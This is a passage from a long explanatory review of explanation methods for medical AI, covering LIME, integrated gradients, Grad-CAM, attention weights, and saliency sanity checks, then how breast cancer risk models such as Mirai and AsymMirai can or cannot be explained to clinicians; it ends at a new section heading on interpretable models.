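The invented features A and B give four possible copies. If all four have equal weight, a least-squares fit produces coefficients of 5 and 6 points, the same as SHAP. If a copy missing one feature counts half as much as the original and a copy missing both counts a quarter, the coefficients become 6 and 7. The patient and the model are the same, but the setting that determines what counts as close has changed. The fitted formula also gives the patient a risk of 12.3% instead of 13%, because a straight-line formula cannot reproduce an interaction. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME because its users choose the weighting by rule of thumb, so its shares need not add up to the score.

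Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is far from linear even close to the patient. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. This is useful because a poor fit signals that the coefficients deserve little weight. But a good fit shows only that the formula matches the model on the altered copies, which may be just as unrealistic as the patients that SHAP creates. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting process itself introduces uncertainty. Because LIME draws its copies at random, a second run can produce a somewhat different list.

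### Integrated gradients

A network's gradient measures how much the score would change if one input changed very slightly. Gradients are easy to obtain because training programs already calculate them to adjust the weights, but ranking inputs by gradient can miss important ones. Suppose a model's risk score rises with a blood marker up to a value of 100 and then levels off. For a patient with a value of 400, a slight change in the marker doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and the marker gets no credit for the high score it produced.

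Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by looking at the whole route to the patient's values. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input, such as a black image, and moves towards the real input in a straight line. At each step it calculates the gradient, and at the end it averages the gradients and multiplies by the distance travelled:

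IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here x is the patient's input, x′ is the baseline, F is the network, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. This gives each pixel or feature a number, and the numbers should add up to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline's. The developer can check this total and use more steps if it is off.

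Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions clustered on lesions, with positive values around the edges and negative values inside. The researchers concluded that the network relied on the boundary of each lesion.

The baseline is the method's weak point. A pixel with the same value as the baseline always gets zero credit, because the factor in front of the integral is zero. With a black baseline, the darkest parts of a mammogram can therefore never get much credit, whatever their effect on the score. These parts are mostly fat, and a breast with a lot of fat and little dense tissue usually has a lower risk, so a black baseline is poorly suited to explaining why a woman's score is low.

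Integrated gradients and SHAP can also disagree when both work as designed. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. The baseline is 0 for both inputs and their values are 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, which is the smaller one along the whole path, while the Shapley method gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers found counterexamples to the original proofs that integrated gradients is the only method meeting certain conditions, and they prove four new versions. Two methods can each be the only one that satisfies its own list of reasonable conditions and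 still explain the same patient's score differently, so a uniqueness proof does not settle which explanation a clinician should see.

### Grad-CAM heatmaps

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the position information in a CNN's last filter layer. This layer consists of grids in which the top left corner corresponds to the top left of the image, and each grid responds to some pattern that the network has learned. Grad-CAM calculates how sensitive the score is to each grid at each position, averages over positions to get one weight per grid, and adds up the grids using those weights. It then sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the original image as a heatmap.

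Suppose a network has two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3. At a position where the grids contain 4 and 2, the total is 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, which appears as a warm colour. Where they contain 0 and 5, the total is −1.5, which the method sets to zero. The second position lowers the risk score, but on the heatmap it looks the same as a position that has no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues discarded negative totals because they wanted to find the object that supported a label such as "cat", but in a risk score, evidence that lowers the risk matters as much as evidence that raises it.

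Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the final grid had 14 by 14 squares. A standard ResNet-18 shrinks an image 32-fold in each direction, so a mammogram of 1,664 by 2,048 pixels would produce a grid of 52 by 64. Each square would cover more than a thousand pixels, and a speck of calcium can be much smaller than that.

More important, the heatmap shows which area affected the score but not why. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their heatmap easily located a cat but did not make clear why the network had called it a "tiger cat". A warm area in the upper outer part of a breast could reflect dense tissue, calcium specks or a metal clip from an old biopsy. Jia and colleagues found all three among the patterns in Mirai's image encoder. The radiologist is likely to assume that the network responded to whatever looks suspicious in that area.

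### Attention weights as explanations

A Transformer calculates attention weights whenever it makes a prediction, so an explanation based on them needs no separate method. The developer reads off the weights, perhaps averages them over several layers, and presents the events with the largest weights as the most important. In the earlier example, tobacco dependence (58%) would rank well ahead of chronic bronchitis (21%).

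The network multiplies each event's attention weight by the event's value list, so the weight alone does not determine how much the event contributes. If tobacco has a weight of 0.58 and chronic bronchitis 0.21, but the relevant number in the value list is 0.1 for tobacco and 1 for bronchitis, tobacco contributes 0.058 and bronchitis 0.21. Information also reaches the score by other routes. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 about recurrent networks with attention, in which a word can also affect the output through the running summary.

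The best-known dispute followed in 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. They tested recurrent networks on language tasks, some of which used hospital notes. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, and Jain and Wallace could frequently replace them with very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. This can happen when two events have similar value lists, because moving weight from one to the other then has little effect on the result.

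Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that finding alternative weights for one case at a time does not show that a trained model could have used them. When they trained whole models to keep the predictions but use different attention, the alternative weights did worse than the originals in a simple diagnostic test, which suggested that the original weights had captured something real. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the definition, and that it may qualify if an explanation only has to be one reasonable account of the prediction. A clinician who wants to know which diagnosis produced the score needs more evidence than the weights alone provide.

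### Testing whether heatmaps depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested faithfulness by reasoning that if an explanation reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. In one experiment they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In another they shuffled the labels of the training images to remove any real link between image and label, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

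Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps even after all the weights were random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without having learned anything. The result for integrated gradients was mixed. Many values switched between positive and negative, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, and a person could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation. The outline remained partly because the method multiplies by the input, so the shape of the original image shows through.

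*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's results depend on the task. The researchers built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. On these images guided backpropagation passed the test, because it highlighted the correct object and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. This weakens the verdict on particular methods, but the check is still worth running. A developer should run it on the medical model itself, with medical images, rather than rely on results from other images, such as photographs of birds.

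Another approach is to change the image and check whether the score changes as the heatmap implies. Roddan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation*, tested heatmaps this way on microscope images of brain tumours. They kept the regions that each heatmap rated highly, suppressed the rest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. They then merged this with two other measures into a combined score, where higher is better. Grad-CAM scored 76.6 on one network and 29.3 on another, with the same images and task. Averaging ten maps, each made with a random part of the network switched off, raised the lower score to 48.0 but the higher one only to 77.7. The quality of a heatmap therefore depends heavily on the network it explains, so a good result in one product is little evidence of how well heatmaps will work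 in another.

Masking also has a flaw, which Sundararajan and colleagues described in 2017. A picture with large parts missing is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. One remedy, called Remove and Retrain, removes the highlighted features from all the training data and trains the network again. But this tests a new network rather than the original, and a hospital that has bought a commercial product usually cannot retrain it.

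### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

For a doctor, the most natural test of a heatmap is whether it highlights the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods on ten chest X-ray findings in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022). Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and three others outlined them separately to show how well people agree. The researchers checked whether the hottest point of each heatmap fell inside the reference outline.

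Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists', and 65.9% lower for lung lesions. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. The model had an AUC of 0.969 for detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but the hottest point on the heatmap fell on the device only 36% of the time.

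Later results from medical imaging vary widely. The 2026 review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a mammography study in which the hottest point fell inside the marked lesion 41% of the time for Grad-CAM and 30% and 35% for two of its variants. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports 91% on 912 lung scans, and the few lesions its heatmaps missed were mostly under 3 millimetres or faint. These studies used different networks and diseases, so the numbers do not show that Grad-CAM works better on CT than on mammograms.

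None of these comparisons tests faithfulness directly. Saporta and colleagues point out that a misplaced heatmap might result from an error in the explanation method or in the model. If the error is in the model, the heatmap may be faithful, as with the chest drains in the first section. The comparison also needs a lesion to outline, which a normal mammogram with a raised five-year risk doesn't have.

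Few studies formally test their explanations. According to the same 2026 review, only one of 179 radiology studies that used explanation methods and were published between 2016 and early 2021 formally measured the quality of the explanations. Aravindkumar and colleagues found that more recent healthcare studies still mostly judged explanations by eye.

### When two methods disagree

Because users can rarely check an explanation against the truth, many run several methods and hope that they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often encountered explanations that disagreed. The researchers then compared six methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, on data about criminal reoffending, credit, news articles and photographs. One of their measures is the share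 of top features that two methods have in common. If each method names five features and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure counts only features with the same rank on both lists.

For the network that classified news articles, agreement on the rank of the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For the reoffending network, 10 of the 15 pairs produced opposite rankings for some people. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked patches of the image or single pixels. LIME and SHAP ranked patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and another gradient method had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels. The methods disagreed about as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, or more.

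Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would decide between them. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know. A clinician with two conflicting heatmaps faces the same choice, and is also tempted to pick the one that matches the diagnosis they already have in mind. The 2026 radiology review warns against this because the doctor would then be using the heatmap to confirm their own view instead of to check the model. It recommends going back to the validation data, reporting the conflict to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and making an independent judgment.

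Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct, as with the smaller-of-two-inputs function, because a gradient measures the effect of a slight change and SHAP measures the difference from an average patient. Methods can also agree and be wrong, for example when they fill in missing values in the same unrealistic way. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree on them. That would spare users the conflict, but the agreement would result from the training and would not show that the explanations were faithful.

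*Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Tomasson and Westerkull, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, shows how much explanations depend on the type of data. It compares two kinds of deep learning model that predict survival in lymphoma, one using a table of clinical facts and the other using PET scans, which show how active tissue is. The models were similarly accurate, with C-indices of 0.77 and about 0.74. For the clinical facts, SHAP and integrated gradients ranked the same features highest and mostly agreed on whether each one raised or lowered the risk.

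For the scans, Tomasson and Westerkull took a version of Grad-CAM that keeps negative values and applied it to different layers of the CNN. The same part of the body appeared to raise the risk in some layers and lower it in others. If a product shows a single heatmap, the developer's choice of layer could therefore reverse its meaning. The thesis is a small study of one disease, but it fits the pattern in Krishna and colleagues' results, where disagreement tended to grow with the number of features. The clinical table had a few named features, while the scans had thousands of unnamed pixels.

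### Finding faults in a model

Defenders of attribution methods have a good reply to much of this criticism. An explanation that is sometimes wrong can still help a developer find faults, because it only has to raise a suspicion that someone can test.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to sort online messages about Christianity from those about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers also cite a medical case in which the patient's identification number was strongly linked to the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. Accuracy figures would not have exposed this, but a list of the most important features would have included the identification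 number.

Sundararajan and colleagues found a design error in a chemistry network when integrated gradients gave identical credit to atoms with different neighbours. The network was not distinguishing between those atoms. In medicine, Aravindkumar and colleagues list a pneumonia model that detected one hospital's metal markers on X-rays, and a melanoma model that responded to the rulers doctors place beside suspicious moles. If a heatmap repeatedly highlights a marker or a ruler, the developer can test whether the model depends on it by covering the object and running the model again.

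Heatmaps can suggest that a model is relying on artifacts even when its predictions are right. Clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, all for images it had classified correctly. They rated the heatmaps' plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average, but in 9 of the heatmaps the model seemed to be responding to an artifact in the image.

Adebayo and colleagues add that a method whose output hardly depends on the model cannot help to debug it. Attribution methods also miss faults that have no location or name. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro". No selection of image patches can explain this label, because the tone covers the whole photograph. Mirai's dependence on the mammography machine may have been a fault of this kind. If the machine's signature was spread across the whole image, a heatmap might have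 shown nothing unusual.

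## What cancer risk models can and cannot show a clinician

A high breast cancer risk score can lead to an MRI scan, a biopsy or several years on a preventive drug. None of these is trivial for a woman who may never develop the disease, and she is likely to ask why her score is high. The score can also decide what care she is entitled to. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* (Pesapane, Nicosia and colleagues, 2025) reports that Swedish law entitles a woman to an additional MRI if her two-year risk exceeds a threshold such as 2.5%.

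With an older tool such as the Tyrer-Cuzick model, a clinician can usually explain a patient's breast cancer risk score to her. The model works from facts she supplied, so the clinician can point to one of them, such as a mother who had breast cancer at 42. Mirai, a deep learning model, can work from the mammogram alone, and then the clinician has no such fact to point to.

### What primary care providers asked for

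*Primary Care Provider Preferences Regarding Artificial Intelligence in Point-of-Care Cancer Screening* (Ahluwalia, Schapira and colleagues, 2025) surveyed doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants about how they would want an AI cancer screening tool to explain its output. The survey went to 733 people, and 99 gave usable answers, a response rate of 14%. Most respondents worked at one academic hospital in Philadelphia, and only 14 said they had used an AI tool in their practice.

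The question described a tool that analyzes a woman's recent mammogram and outputs only whether she needs follow-up. The question also offered three ways to explain that recommendation.

| Explanation | Respondents (of 99) |
|---|---|
| Five-year probability of cancer, with the risk factors that influenced it most | 33 |
| Outlines of suspicious masses on earlier mammograms | 18 |
| Estimate of breast density, with its category | 8 |
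| "No preference for any of these" | 23 |
| No answer | 17 |

Named risk factors were the most popular choice, but only a third of respondents chose them. The answers of the 23 without a preference are hard to interpret, because the wording fits both people who would accept any of the explanations and people who wanted none. Ahluwalia and colleagues suggest that some respondents may not have known enough about AI to see what the options meant. About nine in ten respondents said that their medical training had not prepared them for AI.

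In the same survey, 39% of respondents wanted a breast screening tool to give a recommended time until the next mammogram, and only 16% wanted a five-year probability. Busy clinicians may prefer an instruction to a number, but an instruction gives them less information. Someone has already chosen the threshold at which the advice changes, and the clinician sees neither the threshold nor how close the patient is to it.

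The two most popular explanations, a list of risk factors and an outline around a mass, also suit only some models. The list is possible only if the model uses risk factors, and the outline only if there is a mass to draw around. Neither helps explain a high score on a normal mammogram.

### What the clinician gains in accuracy

Clinicians might accept image models that are hard to explain because these models rank women by risk more accurately. Strand's *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* (2025) describes a large retrospective comparison over five years in which Mirai had an AUC of 0.67 and Tyrer-Cuzick had 0.61. Three programs built to detect existing cancers reached 0.63 to 0.65, so they gave a good part of the improvement over Tyrer-Cuzick without being designed to predict risk.

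The gain looked larger in Mirai's original evaluation, but this result came from Massachusetts General Hospital, whose mammograms were used to train the model. According to Pesapane and colleagues, the 10% of women there with the highest Mirai scores included about 41.5% of those who developed cancer within five years, compared with about 23% for Tyrer-Cuzick.

In the comparison that Strand describes, Mirai's risk percentages were less accurate than its ranking of women by risk. Mirai put 15% of the women at a five-year risk of 3% or more, whereas a conventional model from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US research network, put only 2.6% there. Only half as many cancers occurred as Mirai had predicted. The conventional model was close, with 1.08 observed cancers for each one it predicted. If a clinic offered MRI at a risk of 3%, many of the women Mirai selected would have a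 true risk below 3%. An explanation of which parts of the image raised their scores would not reveal this error.

Adding named risk factors to an image model improves it only a little. For Mirai's predecessor, published in 2019, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.70. In a Swedish study that Strand also reviews, it rose from 0.73 to 0.74 with lifestyle factors, and then to 0.77 with genetic data. More survey respondents chose a list of named risk factors than any other explanation, but such a list would describe a part of the model that adds little to its accuracy. The mammogram probably contains some of the same information as the risk factors, since a network can estimate a woman's age from it.

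A tool that is easy to explain can still be wrong for the patient. A clinician can explain a Tyrer-Cuzick score in full, but in the 2019 study Tyrer-Cuzick had an AUC of 0.45 among African American women, slightly worse than chance, while the image model had 0.69. The confidence intervals were very wide (0.21 to 0.66 for Tyrer-Cuzick and 0.55 to 0.92 for the image model), so the size of the gap is uncertain.

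### Mirai and the difference between the two breasts

The most direct evidence of what Mirai responds to comes from a team led from Duke University that wanted to run it on public collections with images of only one breast. Mirai needs images of both, so the researchers used a mirror image of the available breast for the missing one, and Mirai rated every woman as low risk. When they replaced one breast with a mirror image of the other in complete examinations, Mirai still gave consistently low risks, even to women with lesions that needed action.

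This experiment has the same weakness as covering up part of an image. No real woman has perfectly matching breasts, so the network never saw such an input in training. But the result was consistent, and it makes medical sense because radiologists also compare the two breasts and look more closely when they differ.

The team built AsymMirai, published in 2024, to find out how much of Mirai's accuracy this one comparison could account for. It keeps Mirai's image encoder and drops the Transformer. For each pair of matching views, it compares the encoder's output for the left and right breast at many positions and finds the window, covering 1/25 of the view, where the two differ most. The size of that difference is the pair's score, and the woman's risk score is the average over the two pairs. Because the calculation keeps each position separate, the software can colour the differences on the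 mammogram and draw a box around the window that determined each pair's score.

Unlike a Grad-CAM heatmap, the box faithfully marks the place that the calculation used. However, AsymMirai still compares the encoder's unnamed numbers at that place. A clinician can see where the breasts differ most, but has to judge by eye what the difference is.

The study used 210,067 screening examinations of 81,824 patients. The comparison with Mirai used a separate part of that data, with 16,314 patients for one-year risk and 5,419 for five-year risk.

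| Years ahead | AUC, AsymMirai | AUC, Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

So a single comparison between the breasts keeps much of Mirai's ability to rank women by risk, but it does not reproduce Mirai's scores. The correlation between the two models was about 0.7, so AsymMirai's score accounts for only about half of the variation in Mirai's. The team acknowledges that it cannot explain Mirai's score when the two models disagree about a patient. Running the models side by side and presenting AsymMirai's box as the reason for Mirai's score would therefore be a mistake.

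A later test by Ding, Su and colleagues (2026), reported in *SideAge-RiskNet*, found a wider gap between AsymMirai and Mirai. They ran both models on another selection from the same Emory University collection and on 248 examinations from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. At five years, AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.63 on the Emory images, compared with 0.72 for Mirai. On the Los Angeles images the figures were 0.53 and 0.64, so AsymMirai was hardly better than chance. The Los Angeles set is small, and Ding and colleagues were comparing both models with one of their own, but their results make it harder to argue that Mirai relies mostly on asymmetry.

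Unlike Mirai, their own model can predict which breast is more likely to be affected. Among women who developed cancer in one breast, it identified the side with an AUC of 0.73 on the Emory images and 0.83 on the Los Angeles ones. It also estimates an apparent age for each breast, and the left and right estimates differed more in women who later had cancer. A patient can understand that one of her breasts looks older than the other, but adding the age estimates raised the average AUC for risk only from 0.816 to 0.817, so this difference would be a poor explanation of the risk score.

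### When the box is in the wrong place, and when it stays put

AsymMirai's box may be most useful when it reveals a mistake. One woman in the study had implants in both breasts, but one view left out an implant, and the resulting difference between the breasts gave her a moderate score. Another had a high score because the technician had positioned one breast badly. A radiologist who saw the box could discard both scores. Mirai rightly gave the woman with implants a low risk, but it put the woman whose breast was badly positioned in the 84th percentile and a woman with harmless calcium specks in the 95th. A radiologist who saw only those two percentiles would have had no sign of a mistake.

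The study's most impressive result needs more caution. For women who had been screened several times, the researchers checked whether the box stayed in nearly the same place between examinations, meaning it shifted by no more than 40% of its size. In the 183 women who met this condition and had enough follow-up, the three-year AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.68 for all patients. This suggests that a clinician might trust a score more if it was based on the same tissue two years in a row. Mirai does not allow this check because it does not mark any tissue.

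But only 549 of about 10,000 women with repeat examinations met the condition, and five of those 549 developed cancer. The 0.92 is therefore based on at most five cancers, and a different score for one of these women could change it noticeably. The researchers also chose 40% after seeing where the accuracy improved, so the result needs confirming in other patients.

They had expected the box to rest on abnormal tissue for years before a tumour appeared there. This happened in four of the five women with cancer, whose boxes lay on or next to the place where doctors later found it. But most of the other women had breasts that changed little between examinations. Of the women with steady boxes, 0.9% developed cancer, compared with 2.6% in the whole collection. A steady box may therefore mostly identify women who are unlikely to get cancer, which is useful to know but doesn't show a clinician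 where to look.

The box also does not show whether the score is reliable for that particular woman. Mirai's three-year AUC was 0.77 for White patients and 0.69 for African American patients, and AsymMirai's figures were 0.73 and 0.63. The team attributes the gap to the encoder, which both models share. Only 3.75% of the encoder's training data came from African American patients, who make up 42% of the Emory collection.

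### Tissue patterns and sentences from the radiology report

AsymMirai shows where a difference is, but not what it is. Jia and colleagues described the tissue itself by measuring 93 texture properties in each mammogram square they had grouped using Mirai's encoder. Squares associated with higher risk had more contrast and more irregular brightness than the others. The differences were only about half a standard deviation, so many squares of the two kinds would be hard to tell apart.

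Jia and colleagues conclude that some of these patterns stand in for established risk factors. The share of higher-risk squares rose steadily across the four density categories that radiologists use. Women whose images contributed to the higher-risk groups were also older, at 59.2 years on average compared with 56.3. However, Jia and colleagues think that the local texture adds information beyond overall density.

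They interpret the metal clips and skin markers similarly, as possible signs of a medical history that goes with higher risk. Such a signal can mislead a doctor even if it is statistically sound. If she knows about an earlier biopsy, she may raise her estimate of the patient's risk because of it, then raise it again because the score is high, without realising that the clip from that biopsy contributed to the score. She cannot learn from the study whether this happened, because it describes patterns across thousands of women, not the reasons for one woman's score.

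*Mammo-FM* tries to explain individual cases in words. Its developers trained an image encoder on 821,326 mammograms together with text from or modelled on radiology reports, so that an image of a mass and a sentence describing one produce similar lists of numbers. They then replaced Mirai's encoder with this one and trained the rest of the new network to reproduce Mirai's risk scores.

To explain a score, the method estimates a Shapley value for each of the sparse autoencoder's components, using 100 random orders. It then maps where the most influential component is active in the image. Finally, it sets that component to zero and checks which sentence in the woman's own radiology report loses most of its similarity to the image. In the paper's example, Mirai gave a woman a one-year risk of 0.74. The map pointed to a mass in her left breast, and the sentence identified in her report was "Mass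 in the left breast needs additional imaging."

A clinician can understand this explanation at once, but the radiologist had written it before the software ran. The procedure returns whichever sentence loses the most similarity, so it always returns one, even if the report only says that everything looks normal. The data also contained many findings that radiologists had already noticed. In the Boston University collection that the developers used to train and test the risk model, radiologists had asked for more imaging in 31% of the examinations that preceded a cancer diagnosis, compared with 10% of all examinations. A doctor most needs the explanation in the harder case, when a mammogram with nothing to report gets a high score.

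The explanation also describes a copy of Mirai rather than the original. The two rank women by risk about equally well, with AUCs on the Boston images of 0.85 for the copy and 0.87 for the original. But the copy has a different encoder and may reach a similar score in a different way. A hospital that uses Mirai, rather than the copy, would therefore be showing its doctors an explanation of a different model.

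### Future risk or a cancer already there

The woman with a one-year risk of 0.74 had a visible mass, so her score looks more like a detection than a forecast. If much of Mirai's accuracy comes from such cases, a high score is mainly a reason to look at the mammogram again now. If it comes from identifying women with a general tendency to develop cancer, there may be no suspicious spot on the mammogram, and earlier screening or preventive treatment makes more sense.

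*Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting risk?* tested this with mammograms from the English screening programme. It compared 1,693 women whose screening had found a cancer with 1,693 women without cancer, matched by age, screening site and type of machine. Each woman had two sets of images, one from the visit when the cancer was found (or the equivalent visit for women without cancer) and one from three years earlier, when radiologists had found no cancer.

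Mirai's developers had not built it to detect cancers, but it had an AUC of 0.89 on the later images, compared with 0.67 on the earlier ones. Three programs built for detection had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.88 on the later images and 0.59 to 0.63 on the earlier ones, and the better detectors were generally also better predictors. Three years ahead, Mirai had an AUC of 0.74 for cancers that eventually measured 30 mm or more and 0.64 for those under 10 mm. Large tumours are more likely to have been present at the earlier visit, so the paper concludes that Mirai predicts risk well because it finds early signs of cancer.

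That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't settle it. Nobody checked whether the high scores came from the spot where the cancer later appeared, and the paper acknowledges that the programs might be responding to a change throughout the breast. The results for small cancers are also partial evidence against the conclusion. The detection programs predicted these cancers hardly better than chance, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.56, and Mirai did better. Age can't explain Mirai's advantage, because the women were matched by age, so some of Mirai's score may be a real forecast.

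The AsymMirai study points to the same mixture of detection and prediction. Mirai's AUC fell from 0.84 for cancers within one year to 0.71 within five. The researchers call the one-year figure debatable because the cancer may already exist when the mammogram is taken. They also found that an earlier evaluation on the Emory collection had included diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order to investigate a possible problem. Removing those lowered Mirai's five-year AUC from 0.76 to 0.71.

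One way round the problem is to score signs of cancer and underlying risk separately. AISmartDensity, which Strand helped to develop, does this and adds a third score for masking, the chance that dense tissue would hide a tumour. The developers trained the score for signs of cancer on images of the affected breast from the year before diagnosis. For the risk score, they used images of the healthy breast and images of the affected breast taken at least a year before diagnosis. The masking score imitates the judgment of five radiologists who sorted more than 10,000 mammograms. The combined model had a three-year AUC of 0.67.

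A high score for cancer signs gives a clinician a reason to reread the mammogram, and a high masking score is a reason to use another kind of scan. Strand claims only that the design lends the model "some explainability", which seems fair because a neural network still produces each of the three scores. The labels describe what the developers trained each part to predict, but a part can respond to something else that correlates with it.

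In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, Strand's group used AISmartDensity to choose women for MRI after a negative mammogram, inviting those with roughly the top 7% of scores. Of the 559 women who had the scan, 36 had cancer, or 64 per 1,000, compared with 16.5 per 1,000 in a Dutch trial that chose women with extremely dense breasts. In those 36 women, the high score reflected a cancer that was already there and that the radiologists had not seen. The median size of the invasive tumours was 13 mm. For the other 523 women, only follow-up can show whether the high score predicted a later cancer or was a false alarm. When Strand wrote, the comparison with women assigned to no MRI was not yet available.

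### Cancer models whose inputs have names

Models that work from health records avoid part of this difficulty because a doctor can check their inputs. In Touch with Science's *AI could help gauge cancer risk* (2026) describes a model for people with pancreatic cysts, which are mostly harmless and often turn up on scans ordered for another reason. The researchers used more than 23,000 CT and MRI reports from 8,707 patients at ten hospitals in one US health system. The model combines details from the written reports, such as cyst size and whether the main pancreatic duct has widened, with facts from the medical record, such as family history.

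The researchers excluded scans on which a radiologist had already described a suspicious mass, which partly separates prediction from detection. Some of the remaining scans came from patients whose doctors diagnosed pancreatic cancer, or advanced precancerous changes, in the next 12 months. The model flagged about 82% of these scans and about 9% of the others.

Those percentages can make the model seem more useful than it would be in a clinic. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 scans precede such a diagnosis. The model would flag about 8 of those 10 and 89 of the other 990, so roughly one flagged patient in twelve would have the disease. The other eleven would face more scans, and some would face invasive tests. The study used past records, so it does not show whether the model would lead to earlier diagnoses.

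If the model flags a patient because of a widened duct, the doctor can open the scan and check the duct. Mirai gives the doctor nothing equivalent to check. But knowing the names of the inputs does not show the doctor how the model combined them. A widened duct might matter much more with a large cyst than with a small one. The doctor still needs an attribution method, despite the weaknesses of such methods, or a model simple enough to follow. *The Efficacy of Electronic Health Record-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Early Detection*, a 2026 review of pancreatic cancer models, still lists better interpretability among the requirements for clinical adoption. It also finds that most of the patients these models flag do not have the disease.

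*A Clinical Score to Identify Individuals at High Risk of Pancreatic Cancer* presents a score that a doctor can calculate on paper. It has a maximum of 12 points, based on five findings: a raised level of the tumour marker CA 19-9, a raised level of HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar), a raised liver enzyme, weight loss of 5% or more, and indigestion. A doctor can therefore fully explain a high score to a patient in one sentence. When tested on 52,043 people, the score had an AUC of 0.84. Only 40 of them developed pancreatic cancer, so the AUC is less certain than the size of the group suggests. Of those with 5 points or more, 2.56% developed the disease within two years, compared with 0.047% of the rest, so doctors would have to follow 39 high-scoring people to find one cancer.

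### What the two authorised products show

Breast cancer risk software now on the US market gives its users percentages. Clairity's Allix5, sold as Clairity Breast and authorised by the FDA in 2025, reports a woman's probability of breast cancer within five years. In November 2026 the FDA cleared a second product, DeepHealth's Mammo Risk. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026) describes it as the first cleared image-based risk tool for 3D mammography, which takes a series of X-ray images through the breast.

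According to RadNet's announcement, *DeepHealth Receives FDA Clearance for Mammo Risk*, the software predicts risk over three, four and five years. A doctor can learn a little more from three figures than from one, because they show whether the risk is concentrated in the next few years. But like the yearly terms in Mirai's formula, they divide the risk by time and not by cause.

Yesil Science's *FDA Clears AI Breast Cancer Risk Tool* (2026), a commentary by a physician, reports that Mammo Risk needs no questionnaire and was validated on more than 65,000 screening mammograms from ten US sites. It also reports that the tool performed well in Black women and in women with dense breasts. This evidence helps clinicians judge whether the score is reliable for a particular patient, and many may find it more useful than a heatmap.

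A model that estimates risk from a mammogram without a questionnaire saves the clinic work and avoids patients' mistakes about their relatives. It also gives the doctor no family history to correct. If the patient's sister has just been diagnosed with breast cancer, the doctor knows that this matters, but she has no rule for adding it to the percentage and cannot tell how much of the family's risk the mammogram already reflects.

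## Interpretable models and whether they are less accurate

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using black boxes for serious decisions. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. One reason to avoid them is that if a model has a visible term for family history, a doctor can update a patient's risk score herself when the patient's sister develops breast cancer.

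The alternative is an interpretable model. Logistic regression is the most familiar, but others can fit more complicated patterns or work with images. Whether interpretable models are less accurate than deep networks depends largely on the type of data, though many developers believe that all of them are.

### Point scores and rules

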